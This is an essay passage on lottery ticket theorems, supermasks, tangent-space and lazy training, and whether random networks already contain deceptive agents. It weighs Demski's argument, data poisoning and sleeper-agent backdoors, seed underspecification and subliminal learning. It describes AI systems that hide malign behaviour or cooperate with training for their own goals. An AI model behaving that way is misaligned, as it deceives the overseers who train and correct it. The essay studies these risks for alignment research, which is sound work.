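Their proof constructs an approximation of a smaller "target" network one weight at a time. To reproduce a connection that multiplies its input by 0.6, the random network has an extra layer of many units, and the mask keeps two whose input and output weights have a product of about 0.6 in each unit. Two are needed because a max(0, …) unit can pass on only one sign of input. A close match is rare, so the extra layer has to be very wide. For a target with l layers of d units and an error of at most ε, the width grows polynomially, roughly as d⁵l²/ε².

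Adding several random weights together is a far better way to approximate a target weight than looking for a single random weight close to it. Suppose the target is 0.6, and five parallel paths between two units have the random weights 0.71, −0.32, 0.25, −0.08 and 0.44. The mask decides which paths stay, and the signals along those paths add up. The closest single weight is 0.71, which is off by 0.11, but 0.25 + 0.44 − 0.08 = 0.61, which is off by 0.01. The same five weights can also match a target of −0.4, since −0.32 − 0.08 = −0.4. Without a mask, all five add up to 1.00, so the connection passes its input on unchanged.

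The random subset-sum problem is to approximate a target number by adding up a subset of some random numbers. Five numbers have 32 subsets, and each additional number doubles the count. George Lueker proved in 1998 that about log(1/ε) random numbers are enough to come within ε of every target in a fixed range. Using the closest single number instead of a sum would take about 1/ε random numbers. Pensia, Nagle and colleagues used Lueker's result to prove a theorem about whole networks in *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum* (2020).

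The targets F in their theorem are all the fully connected networks with l layers, at most d units per layer, and weights small enough that no layer lengthens the list of numbers it receives. The random network g has 2l layers and weights drawn evenly between −1 and 1, and its extra layers have a width of

C · d · log(d²l / min(ε, δ))

for some constant C. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the random draw, every target F has a mask m for which

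|F(x) − g(x; m ⊙ θ₀)| < ε  for every input x of length at most 1.

Malach and colleagues showed that a random network would probably contain any one target fixed in advance. Pensia and colleagues proved that a single successful draw contains all the targets at once. Their theorem also holds for normally distributed weights, with different constants.

The width can't be much smaller, because a network with N weights has only 2ᴺ masks and every distinguishable target needs its own. Specifying one target weight between −1 and 1 to within 0.01 means choosing among 100 values, which takes nearly seven yes-or-no decisions, and so roughly seven random weights. In practice, Pensia and colleagues needed about nine. They used an optimisation program to rebuild each of the 397,000 weights in a trained MNIST network as a sum of random numbers, drawing 3.7 million numbers in all. The rebuilt network kept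 its accuracy of 97.19%. The calculation took 21.5 hours on 36 processor cores and required the trained weights as input.

At about the same time, Orseau, Hutter and Rivasplata (2020), in *Logarithmic Pruning is All You Need*, proved a similar result using a different distribution, which produces many weights close to zero. They calculated the bounds for a target of ten layers with 100 units each, an error of 0.01 and a 1% chance of failure. The bound of Malach and colleagues requires 2 × 10¹⁵ random units per target weight, and their own requires 630. A layer of the target has 10,000 weights, so the random network would still need 6.3 million units where the target has 100. Pensia and colleagues avoid much of this increase in size by using the same random weights for several target weights.

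In all these theorems, the random network is larger than the networks it contains. They don't guarantee that a network at initialisation contains its own trained version, or any other network of the same size.

### Transformers

The early proofs covered fully connected networks, and later ones added convolutional layers. Language models are transformers, which move information between words by a mechanism called attention. Attention multiplies one word's list of numbers by a query matrix and the other words' lists by a key matrix, then multiplies the results together to calculate how much weight to give each of the other words. The earlier proofs don't cover this multiplication of one matrix's output by another's.

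Earlier proofs used two random layers to imitate one target layer. *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms* (Otsuka, Chijiwa and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to attention, where the query and key matrices already act one after the other. Together, the random query and key matrices can imitate the product of the target's query and key matrices. The same method works for the two matrices that determine what information moves. For an attention mechanism with H parallel heads and inputs of dimension d, the random version needs an inner width of about d · log(H · d^(3/2) / ε), regardless of the length of the text.

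In a test on a small artificial task, Otsuka and colleagues found that the error shrank as 0.8 · e^(−0.06n), where n is the inner width, so it halved with about every 12 units of extra width. They also extended the theorem to complete transformers, but only those without normalisation layers, which keep signals at a steady size and are standard in language models. To test realistic models, they ran edge-popup on three sizes of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, using text from Wikipedia. The masked random models came close to the trained ones when the query and key weights started about 2.8 times larger than usual. Random transformers therefore probably contain working language models, though the experiments only covered GPT-2, which is small and old by current standards.

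### Harmful and harmless functions in the same draw

A wide enough random network contains an approximation of every function that a network of a given smaller size can compute, including harmful functions. For example, if a small network can screen requests to a laboratory and refuse the dangerous ones, reversing the signs of its output weights gives a network that approves the dangerous requests and refuses the rest. Both small networks meet the conditions of Pensia and colleagues' theorem, so a single random network contains approximations of both.

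A wide enough random network almost certainly contains a harmful sub-network, even if training will make the network safe. The presence of one is therefore no evidence of danger, and a reliable test for harmful sub-networks would give a positive result for almost every such network.

Deleting the harmful sub-network would not achieve much either. Removing 0.25 from the five numbers above rules out the sum 0.25 + 0.44 − 0.08 = 0.61 for the target 0.6, but 0.71 − 0.08 = 0.63 is nearly as good. A real layer offers far more substitutes. A broader cut can make a target unreachable. For example, removing both negative numbers rules out −0.4, but it also rules out every other negative target, including the useful ones.

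Wentworth's objection about dog recognition also applies here. The five paths together multiply their input by 1.00, regardless of what any subset could do alone. The random image classifiers perform at chance until a mask removes most of the interference. These sub-networks are therefore not circuits, and researchers dispute whether a random network "contains" a deceptive agent in any sense that should cause concern.

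Frankle and Carbin's conjecture about training would still be a reason to take these sub-networks seriously. Orseau and colleagues suggest a version of it in which gradient descent acts like a mask, pruning connections by driving their weights to zero. This fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that masking does some of what training does. But ordinary training also changes the weights that it doesn't drive to zero, and the theorems cover only what a mask could select. They don't show whether gradient descent would select a sub-network, or which one. Even if the suggestion is right, the data and the training objective would determine which one it selects, because the random initial weights contain both harmful and harmless candidates.

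### The information is in the mask

The number of possible masks determines how much information a mask can contribute. There are about 6 × 10¹³⁹ ways to keep 100 weights out of 1,000, so specifying one takes log₂ of that number, or about 464 bits (answers to yes-or-no questions). The random weights contribute no information about the task, because the program draws them without reference to it. Zhou and colleagues point out that a computer can regenerate them from a single seed, the number that starts a random number generator. One can therefore store a classifier made with a supermask by saving the seed and the mask.

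By the same calculation, choosing 30% of the 69 million weights in the Wide ResNet-50 takes about 61 million bits, or 7.6 megabytes. These figures are upper limits on how much information about the task the mask must contain, because many masks may work equally well. Still, if a trillion of the possible masks on 1,000 weights worked, picking one of them would take more than 420 bits.

The theorems imply that if a small enough network could hold the knowledge of how to make a pathogen, a larger random network would have a mask that reproduces it. Random weights can hardly contain that knowledge, so it would be in the choice of mask. Whoever chose the mask would need to have the knowledge already, just as Pensia and colleagues' program needed the trained weights. Somebody inspecting random weights with no data and no description of the danger lacks the information needed to choose that mask,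 which is also why masks chosen without data are limited in what they can do.

Having data doesn't make the search for a good mask easy. Malach and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can guarantee the best mask for every possible distribution of data, because it would also solve training problems known to be hard. Orseau and colleagues write, "Pruning is as hard as learning." Searching random weights for a sub-network is therefore not a general shortcut around training. These are worst-case results, however, and edge-popup often finds good masks in practice, as gradient descent often finds good weights.

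### Robust scratch tickets

Most searches for supermasks aim at accuracy on ordinary test images. In *Drawing Robust Scratch Tickets*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2021) asked whether a random network already contains sub-networks that resist attacks, a property closer to safety. An attacker can often make an image classifier fail by changing an image too slightly for a person to notice. The usual defence, adversarial training, trains the weights on images altered in this way.

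They froze the random weights and learned a mask in two alternating steps. The program first altered each training image, within a set limit, to raise the loss as much as possible, then updated the mask to lower the loss on the altered images. On CIFAR-10, a random ResNet-18 with 80% of its weights removed came within 2.1 percentage points of the full, adversarially trained network's accuracy on attacked images, and within 2.4 points on ordinary ones.

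The ImageNet comparison used networks of similar final size. At the weaker of two attack strengths, a sub-network with 10.6 million weights, taken from a ResNet-101 with random weights, correctly classified 40.7% of attacked images and 60.6% of ordinary ones. An adversarially trained ResNet-18 with 11.2 million weights correctly classified 37.1% and 56.3%. The sub-network had the advantage of coming from a network about four times as large as the ResNet-18. A sub-network of 9.4 million weights from the smaller ResNet-50 did worse than the trained ResNet-18 on both kinds of image.

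Fu and colleagues describe this robustness as "inborn", which is misleading because their search trained the mask adversarially. It used labelled images, an attack that generated altered versions of them, and a loss that favoured masks robust to those versions. A similar search could probably find sub-networks with harmful properties if the harm could be scored equally well. Finding one would mostly confirm that the scoring and optimisation had worked, since the theorems already imply that such sub-networks exist.

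The search also depended on removing individual connections. When Fu and colleagues could remove only whole channels, the convolutional equivalent of units, they found no sub-network with decent robustness. This agrees with Malach and colleagues' result that, in networks with one middle layer, removing whole units is only as powerful as leaving the middle layer random and training the output weights. That method can't efficiently imitate even a single max(0, …) unit. The claim that a random network contains everything therefore applies to removing individual connections, and an inspector who examined whole units would be searching a much more limited set of sub-networks.

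Fu and colleagues took several robust sub-networks of different sparsity from the same random weights and found that attacks designed for one often failed against another. They used this to build a defence that switches between sub-networks at random, so that an attacker can't know which one will process the image. The same result is discouraging for anyone trying to remove a property before training, because one set of random weights can contain several sub-networks that have the property but respond differently to the same test.

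## The argument that random networks already contain deceptive agents

Abram Demski argued in *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* (2021) that some versions of the lottery ticket hypothesis seem to imply that a network contains deceptive circuits before training begins.

1. Developers train a network with a training regime T.
2. Somebody clever enough could construct a second regime, T′, which would train the same network to do nearly or exactly the same on T's examples but to behave malignly on some others.
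3. On lottery-ticket reasoning, the ticket that allows T′ to work is already in the network when the developers train it on T.
4. Training on T could plausibly find this ticket too. The ticket performs well on T, so nothing in T counts against it, and the developers may end up with a network that behaves as if they had used T′.

Demski devised the argument as an objection to one form of the lottery ticket hypothesis, because the argument's conclusion seemed silly to him. He wrote that the mere existence of T′ didn't seem a sufficient reason to expect trouble from training on T, but he was less sure by the time he published the argument.

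Demski was mainly challenging an assumption behind some proposals for safe training, which suppose that a network starts out free of deception and then argue that each step of training keeps it that way. He pointed out that people work mostly on the argument about training steps and take the starting point for granted. A method that can steer training away from deception only while the network has none would fail at once if the random weights already contained some. One commenter replied that a trace of deception might be harmless, because a network must already be fairly good at lying before lying improves its score. Demski agreed that this could be true of some training methods, but thought that anyone defending such a method has to show it.

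### What data poisoning contributes

When Demski wrote the post, he had heard that people studied regimes like T′ but couldn't find their work. Gwern pointed him to data poisoning. An attacker might add a small yellow square to a few hundred training photographs and label them all "cat". The trained classifier then handles ordinary photographs normally but labels anything with a yellow square a cat. Researchers have since deliberately trained language models to have hidden behaviour, as in *Sleeper Agents*. Step 2 is therefore well supported, at least for simple triggers.

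Poisoning supports step 3 less directly. T and T′ start from the same random weights, and the poisoned examples add no new weights but only change how training adjusts the existing ones. Whatever becomes a backdoor in T′ must therefore have been there in some form from the start.

But the same reasoning applies to everything a network can learn. If some set of examples would teach it chess, the material for playing chess was also there from the start. Kokotajlo made this objection with an analogy. Suppose somebody could brainwash you to become violent on hearing a codeword but otherwise behave as you always have. The "ticket" that makes this possible is inside you now, but it is just you, and the codeword will do nothing because nobody has brainwashed you. Similarly, T′ may create the deception rather than uncover it.

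Poisoning also produces something weaker than a deceptive agent. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, uses "deceptive alignment" for the fully developed kind of deception that Wheaton discusses. For practical purposes, Demski prefers to ask whether a system appears aligned until an opportune moment and then changes. A classifier that responds to yellow squares comes close to passing this behavioural test, but it has no aim of its own, so the poisoning attacks don't show that any T′ would produce an agent.

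Demski accepted that Kokotajlo's objection fits the original lottery ticket hypothesis and would relieve the worry. A winning ticket in Frankle and Carbin's sense still has to learn its task, so T′ would have to teach it the malign behaviour. But he thought the objection fitted less well with a different hypothesis, under which the trained function is present before training in a much stronger sense.

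### The tangent-space hypothesis

Wentworth proposed this version in *Updating the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. He doubted that random networks contain sub-networks that recognise dogs, and suggested looking for the tickets elsewhere. If θ is a network's current list of weights and θ₀ the initial one, then for small changes

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

The gradient ∇f(x; θ₀) lists how much the output for input x changes per unit change in each initial weight. Each choice of θ − θ₀ makes the right-hand side a different function of x, and the tangent space is the set of all these functions. The hypothesis is that training moves the weights of a large network so little that the trained network is very nearly a function in this space.

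In the toy network, the weights 0.6 and −0.8 lead into h₁, −0.5 and 0.9 lead into h₂, and 0.5 and 0.7 connect those units to the output. The table shows the gradient for each input. Every entry for (0, 0) is zero.

| Initial weight | Effect on output for (1, 0) | for (0, 1) | for (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
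| 0.7 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

The row for −0.5 is non-zero only when both inputs are on, although no unit in the network detects that combination. A comment under Wentworth's post similarly argues that the hypothesis requires only weights whose effect on the output depends on whether there is a dog in the picture, not a neuron that detects dogs.

Rows can also be added together. Suppose the right answers are 1 for (1, 0), 0 for (0, 1) and 1 for (1, 1), so that the network detects the first input. The initial outputs are 0.30, 0.63 and 0.28. According to the linear formula, raising the weight 0.6 by 1.4, lowering the weight 0.9 by 0.9 and raising the weight −0.5 by about 1.93 gives exactly the right answers, so the tangent space contains the detector. But the real network with those new weights outputs 2.0, 0 and 1.6, because such a large change switches on units that were inactive. In a very wide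 network, thousands of weights can contribute to the change, so each needs to move only slightly and the formula stays accurate.

Sub-networks play almost no part in this version. Alex Flint wrote in *Understanding the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* that he couldn't see how to divide a tangent space into tickets, and a commenter explained that every function in the space is a ticket. Under both hypotheses, training selects from candidates fixed at the start and doesn't construct anything new. The commenter contrasted this with evolution, which took a long time to build anything like an agent, whereas a process that only selects could find one among its first candidates.

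This is why Demski's argument depends more on the tangent-space hypothesis than on the original one. In the tangent space, the ticket for T′ is already a complete function, including the malign behaviour, so T′ adds nothing to it.

### Does training pick a ticket at random?

Because large networks have more weights than training examples, many functions in the tangent space fit the data perfectly. Wentworth, citing work by Mingard and colleagues, wrote that training effectively picks one of them at random. Kokotajlo raised the danger of deception in a comment on *Parsing Abram on Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, Flint's summary of Demski's post. If training discards every ticket with a less than perfect score and chooses at random from the rest, each deceptive agent that scores well has the same chance as any other remaining ticket. Kokotajlo expected these agents to outnumber the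 aligned agents that score well, which would make deception the likely result.

He had suggested the opposite to Demski, that benign tickets might outnumber and drown out the deceptive one. Demski thought this could answer his worry "if the math works out" for a particular training method. Nobody in these discussions counted the tickets, and it isn't clear how one would. Wheaton, who puts deceptive alignment at under 1% by default, would presumably not accept Kokotajlo's expectation.

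The randomness Wentworth describes comes from the draw of the initial weights, θ₀. Once they are fixed, the choice isn't random. The change to the weights starts at zero, and each step of gradient descent adds a combination of the training examples' gradients. In the linear picture, with squared error and small steps, gradient descent therefore ends at the weight change with the smallest sum of squares among those that fit the data.

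The toy network shows how this affects step 4. Suppose T requires only an output of 1 on (1, 0) and 0 on (0, 1), and T′ also requires the "malign" output of 1 on (1, 1). A solution to T′ exists in the tangent space and scores perfectly on T. But the −0.5 weight has no effect on either of T's examples, so training on T never changes it. In the linear approximation, the output for (1, 1) ends up at about −0.13 rather than 1.

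More generally, any solution to T′ also solves T, so it can't be a smaller change than the smallest solution to T. Training on T reaches a solution to T′ only if the smallest change that fits T also produces the malign answers. Step 4 relies on T not penalising the deceptive ticket, but gradient descent moves towards the ticket only if something in training favours it. This doesn't prove that training on T is safe, because the smallest solution could itself behave badly on unfamiliar inputs. The possibility of poisoning isn't evidence for or against such behaviour.

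### When the linear picture holds

The hypothesis has a solid mathematical basis in a special case. Theorists describe learning in the linear picture with the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much training on one input affects the output for another:

Θ(x, x′) = Σᵢ ∂f(x)/∂θᵢ · ∂f(x′)/∂θᵢ

For the toy network, the kernel between two inputs is calculated by multiplying their columns of the table entry by entry and adding the results. The kernel between (0, 1) and (1, 1) is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.85, so training on one strongly affects the output for the other. Between (1, 0) and (1, 1) it is zero. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) explains that if the layers become infinitely wide under the standard normalisation, the weights barely move and the kernel stays the same throughout training. Researchers call this lazy training. In the opposite case, called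 rich training or feature learning, the network's internal representations change to suit the task.

Whether training is lazy depends on scale as well as width. In *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) traced laziness to a choice of scale that researchers often make without noticing. If a network's output is multiplied by 100, the weights need to move only about a hundredth as far to correct a given error. The part of the change that the linear formula misses depends on the square of that movement, so it shrinks by a factor of 10,000. Multiplying by 100 then leaves it a hundred times smaller relative to the linear part. Chizat and colleagues found that convolutional image classifiers performed worse when trained lazily, and concluded that lazy training is unlikely to explain the success of neural networks on difficult tasks.

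In a comment on Wentworth's post, the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy proposed a direct test by solving for the best function in a random network's tangent space and comparing it with the result of ordinary training. Someone replied that people had already done this for infinitely wide networks, and that the linear versions did worse "but not by a lot" on problems that weren't especially hard. Among later comments under *Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, one expresses doubt that the linear picture applies to the latest language models, and another cites results in which it does substantially worse even for plain networks.

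Work on language models now treats laziness as a fault to avoid. *MuCon* (2026) gives a precise criterion. A representation h is lazy if

|Δh − Δh_lin| / |Δh_lin| → 0

as the network grows, where Δh is the actual change during training and Δh_lin is the change according to the linear formula. Whether this happens in a transformer depends partly on a scaling exponent, α. Each layer adds its output to the signal it receives, and designers can shrink that output as the number of layers L increases:

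h_{ℓ+1} = h_ℓ + L^(−α) · W₂W₁h_ℓ

Suppose training a network with L layers changes each of the matrices W₁ and W₂ by an amount proportional to L^(α−1). The linear formula covers only the effect of changing one matrix at a time, which is about L^(−α) · L^(α−1) = L^(−1). Changing both together adds a joint effect of about L^(−α) · L^(2α−2) = L^(α−2). The ratio of the joint effect to the linear one is therefore L^(α−1). With α = 0.5, this ratio is 0.1 for 100 layers and shrinks as the network gets deeper, so the layers become lazy. With α = 1, the ratio doesn't depend on depth.

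Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't be lazy*, trained language models with up to 1.9 billion weights and found that α = 1 worked best. Compared with a common method that adjusts only for width, it reduced the computation needed by 11.8% for models of the best shape and by 34.4% for models with 179 layers. Some of that saving comes from learning rates that remain suitable as the model gets deeper. *Learning Rate Transfer and Feature Learning Across Depth for Constrained Spectral Optimizers* (2026) largely removes this effect from the comparison by reporting the best loss over a range of learning rates at each depth. Of the three exponents compared, 0, 0.5 and 1, only α = 1 made deeper models systematically better.

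A network can also leave the linear regime during training. Some small networks first memorise their training examples and learn the general rule much later, which researchers call grokking. *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias* (2026) cites an interpretation by Kumar and colleagues in which the late improvement marks a change from lazy learning (the linear regime) to rich learning. If that is right, the tangent space at initialisation may describe the memorising phase quite well but not contain the solution the network eventually finds.

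People disagree about whether lazy networks learn features, partly because they define features differently. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) proposes a definition under which features do develop in the lazy regime, although in networks with one hidden layer that layer's output remains random and fixed. Demski's argument depends instead on whether the set of functions the network can reach is fixed at the start, and in ordinary training it generally isn't. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that the frozen kernel "cannot be the crux of deep learning," because under it nothing that happens inside the network affects how the network learns.

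The linear picture is more accurate for fine-tuning, in which developers adapt a pre-trained language model to a narrower task. According to *Curvature-Guided LoRA* (2026), experiments support it in this setting. In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) added a penalty for moving away from the pre-trained weights and proved a limit on how far the result can drift from its linear version. They also note that fine-tuning without such a penalty isn't always linear, and that too strong a penalty can harm performance. Demski's argument is therefore more plausible for fine-tuning than for training from scratch. But the tangent space of a pre-trained model reflects everything the model has already learned from its data, so it is too late to remove anything before that learning takes place.

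### "Contain" as a working circuit

The disagreement depends heavily on what it means for a random network to contain something. In the most demanding sense, the network already has a working circuit. Wentworth thinks the lottery picture requires this sense. If one neuron already responded to dogs, gradient descent could strengthen its connections to the output, and it would be accurate to say that training picks a winner.

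He thinks such a neuron is implausible for anything complicated. The number of possible functions grows faster than exponentially with the size of the input, and the number of possible circuits also grows enormously, so no network is large enough to have a neuron for most of them. Very small circuits are an exception, and some random neurons probably detect edges. Flint adds that a good sub-network needn't appear anywhere in the full network, because each neuron's output mixes the outputs of exponentially many sub-networks.

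One commenter asked why a single neuron had to respond to dogs. Gradient descent could just as easily find a weighted combination of neurons that does, so Wentworth's requirement is probably too strict. But relaxing it doesn't make a random network much more likely to contain a deceptive agent. An agent needs a model of its situation, an objective, and a way of choosing actions that serve the objective, and a random network would need to contain all three working together. Step 3 almost certainly fails in this sense. Step 4 would be most convincing here, since gradient descent can strengthen a working circuit that improves the score, but there would be no deceptive agent for it to strengthen.

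### "Contain" as a sub-network under some mask

Step 3 is easy to satisfy if "contain" means that applying some mask to the network would leave the agent. The strong lottery ticket theorems imply that a wide enough random network contains an approximation of any agent that a smaller network of the right kind could implement.

A commenter on Flint's summary objected that a rock contains many deceptive agents in the same sense that a random network does. If we view the rock as a giant mixture of computations, some of them will surely implement a deceptive agent. A comment under Wentworth's post compares the idea to a sculptor claiming that the statue was already in the stone. This is true in a way, but the information is in the choice of what to cut, as it is with a supermask.

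The comparison with a rock isn't quite fair, because gradient descent changes a network's behaviour and could in principle bring out something hidden. But the mask sense doesn't explain how training would get to the agent, and Wentworth's objection about dog recognition is a reason to doubt that it would. Step 4 is therefore unsupported in this sense, however large the network.

### "Contain" as a direction that training can strengthen

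The tangent-space hypothesis describes a sense between these two, in which the network doesn't yet do the task, but some combination of small changes to its weights would make it do so. Simple mathematical tasks provide good examples. In modular addition, the network adds numbers that wrap around, like hours on a clock, and each trained neuron represents them with a wave of a single frequency. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) shows that each neuron starts with a random mixture of frequencies, which compete during training until one dominates. This is usually a frequency that was large at the start and whose input and output waves were already nearly in step. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) extends the result to a broader family of mathematical operations, where the component with the largest initial magnitude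 comes to dominate, and does so faster the larger its initial lead.

In these cases, training does strengthen something that was present in the random weights. As in the neural race reduction, this depends on the initial weights being small. More importantly, every competing frequency helps with the task in the training data. The random initial weights determine which of several useful components wins, but not whether training rewards a component that is useful only outside the training data.

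Step 3 holds in this sense as long as training stays in the linear regime and the network has enough weights, because the tangent space can then usually fit any finite list of answers, including those of T′. Outside that regime, step 3 holds only partly, because training creates directions that weren't available at the start. Step 4 fails for malign behaviour that is separate from the task, such as the answer for (1, 1), which T doesn't specify.

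It could still succeed if the same direction improved performance on T and caused harm elsewhere. Demski describes how this might happen in an agent that keeps its goal separate from its knowledge of the world. Training can raise such an agent's score by improving its knowledge without correcting its goal, and the agent may then cooperate with training for its own reasons. This is the most serious remaining version of the worry, but it requires an agent that already has a goal, and neither the poisoning attacks nor the tangent-space formula shows that random weights contain such an agent.

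Removing such a direction would be easiest in the regime where Demski's argument is strongest. Deleting the weight −0.5 from the toy network before training makes the columns for (0, 1) and (1, 1) identical, so in the linear picture the network can never give the two inputs different answers. Training on T′ then cannot produce the malign behaviour, but the network also cannot learn anything useful that depends on telling the two inputs apart. In a wide network, many other weights would have similar effects, and somebody would have to delete all of them.

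In ordinary training, the effect of the deletion doesn't last. The first example in T′ requires a higher output for (1, 0), so gradient descent raises the weight that starts at 0.6. Once that weight passes 0.8, the unit h₁ also switches on for (1, 1), and the network can then learn all three answers without the deleted weight. Cutting out a direction before training is therefore likely to work best in lazy networks, which developers of language models have good reason to avoid.

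## How much the initial weights decide about the trained network

Removing a danger before training can work only if the initial weights affect whether it appears. The toy network is one reason to think they might, since its output for an input outside the training data still depended on the randomly drawn initial weight of −0.5.

Researchers can look for the same effect in real networks by training one design many times on the same data and changing only the random seed. But the seed usually controls both the initial weights and the order of the training examples. Someone inspecting an untrained network sees only the weights, so researchers need to separate the two influences.

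### Equal test scores, different behaviour

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On ordinary test examples, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and any two copies agreed on about 93% of the answers. The team then tested the copies on sentences designed to catch models that merely match words. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply that the lawyer visited the doctor. On swaps like this one, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% (guessing would give 50%). According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues later found that the copies that used grammar and the copies that matched words had settled in separate valleys of low error.

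This result is weak evidence about random initial weights, because all 100 copies started from the same pre-trained BERT. They differed only in the order of the training examples and in the random weights of a small classifier on top.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) called the general problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different networks that do about equally well on held-out data of the same kind as the training data. These networks may behave very differently on other data, and because the procedure has no criterion for choosing among them, which one it returns can depend on something as arbitrary as the seed.

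"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" reports results for 50 ResNet-50 classifiers trained on ImageNet that differed only in their random seeds. Their average accuracy was 75.9% on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated images, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A network's accuracy on ordinary images gave little indication of its accuracy on corrupted ones. On ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings, two networks gave different answers for an average of 51% of the images, compared with 16% on the ordinary test images.

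D'Amour and colleagues found similar variation in medical and language models. They trained ten classifiers for eye disease that differed only in their random initialisation at the fine-tuning stage. The classifiers' performance varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. They also trained BERT from scratch five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times. The models' reliance on gender stereotypes varied with the random seed at both stages. One test of this compared how similar the models rated "a doctor is walking" to "a woman is walking" and to "a man is walking".

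Some variation between seeds is only noise from small test sets. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tuning runs for each of two sizes of BERT. The smaller model's error rates had a standard deviation of 0.80 points on the test set, but only an estimated 0.21 on an unlimited supply of similar examples. For the larger model the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so most of its variation was real. D'Amour and colleagues also checked for such noise and found that the differences on ObjectNet were larger than chance would explain.

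Underspecification supports one part of Demski's argument, because ordinary training data do leave open how a network behaves on unusual inputs. It doesn't show that the initial weights determine that behaviour. In the ResNet-50 experiment, a new seed changed more than the initial weights, and even if the initial weights as a whole had a clear effect, that wouldn't identify which of them were responsible.

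### Language models trained from different seeds

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, extended this kind of study to the pre-training of more modern language models. They used Pythia, a family of models with public training data, and compared ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Each new run had different initial weights and a different data order.

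Average accuracy was mostly stable across seeds, but the models agreed less on individual answers. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On two of the multiple-choice tests, agreement was about 0.7 after 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps, then fell and settled at about 0.5. Linguistic abilities still appeared at similar stages of training in all the models.

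Two of the ten largest models were outliers in accuracy, and both had sudden jumps in training loss. Gender bias, the measure closest to safety, varied widely between seeds, but van der Wal and colleagues attribute this to unreliable benchmarks rather than real differences between the models.

The PolyPythias collection also includes "weight-seed" models, which are labeled as having different initial weights but the same data order as the original Pythia-160M. They were intended to isolate the effect of the initial weights, but Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that the models don't vary those weights. The files saved at step 0 contain different random weights, but those saved at step 1 match the original model exactly, apparently because of a reset. Comparing these models therefore doesn't measure the effect of the initial weights.

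Because of the mistake, the weight-seed models had the same initial weights and data order as the original. They differed only in the optimiser's record of past gradients, which still contained a first gradient calculated before the reset. By the end of training, their weights were about as far from the original's as those of models that had seen the data in a different order. A tiny disturbance after the initial weights were drawn was enough to change the final weights this much, though distance between weights doesn't measure difference in behaviour. In the instability test on image classifiers, copies of one untrained network also usually ended up in different valleys.

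### Subliminal learning

The best evidence that initial weights have a lasting effect comes from subliminal learning, in which one model acquires a trait from another through seemingly unrelated data. Alex Cloud and colleagues first described it in 2025. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the usual procedure. Researchers give a "teacher" model a trait, for example by instructing it to love cats. They ask the teacher to continue sequences of numbers, then fine-tune a "student" model on the requests and replies. Finally, they ask the student about animals.

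Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with about 7 billion weights. The model named the cat as its favourite animal in 3.1% of replies before fine-tuning, 2.9% after fine-tuning on numbers from an unbiased teacher, and 91.1% after fine-tuning on numbers from the cat-loving teacher.

Cloud and colleagues found that the effect did not occur when teacher and student had different starting points. In the language model experiments, though, a "shared initialisation" usually means that teacher and student are copies of one fully trained model, so they share everything that model has learned as well as its random initial weights.

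Cloud and colleagues' second experiment uses a digit classifier and does start from random weights. Kitkana and Arora (2026) repeated it in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*. The network has ten outputs for the ten digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher trains on MNIST digits using only the ten digit outputs. The student starts from the teacher's initial random weights and sees no digits or labels. It trains only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of pure noise.

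The student still learns to recognise digits. Over 100 seeds, Kitkana and Arora's student networks classified an average of 55% of test digits correctly, ranging from 26% to 76%. Li and colleagues, using a network with one middle layer, reached 75% when teacher and student shared their initial weights. When the student started from a different random draw, accuracy was 9.5%, about the same as guessing.

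The ability passes through the layers that all the outputs share. Li and colleagues' students still reached 73% accuracy when only those layers could change, but stayed at chance when those layers were frozen and only the weights leading to the extra outputs could change.

### Why the starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem for the case in which the teacher takes one small training step. Let Δ_T be the resulting change in its weights. The student starts from the same weights and imitates some output of the teacher on an input x. Let J contain the gradients of that output with respect to the weights. The teacher's output has then changed by about JΔ_T. With squared error and a learning rate of η, the student's first step is Δ_S ≈ ηJᵀJΔ_T, where Jᵀ is J with rows and columns exchanged. The two steps are therefore related by

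Δ_S · Δ_T ≈ η‖JΔ_T‖² ≥ 0

A squared length can't be negative, so to this approximation the student doesn't move away from the teacher for any x. The teacher's step lowered its training loss, so the student's step either lowers that loss too or leaves it unchanged. The calculation uses the same linear formula as the tangent-space hypothesis.

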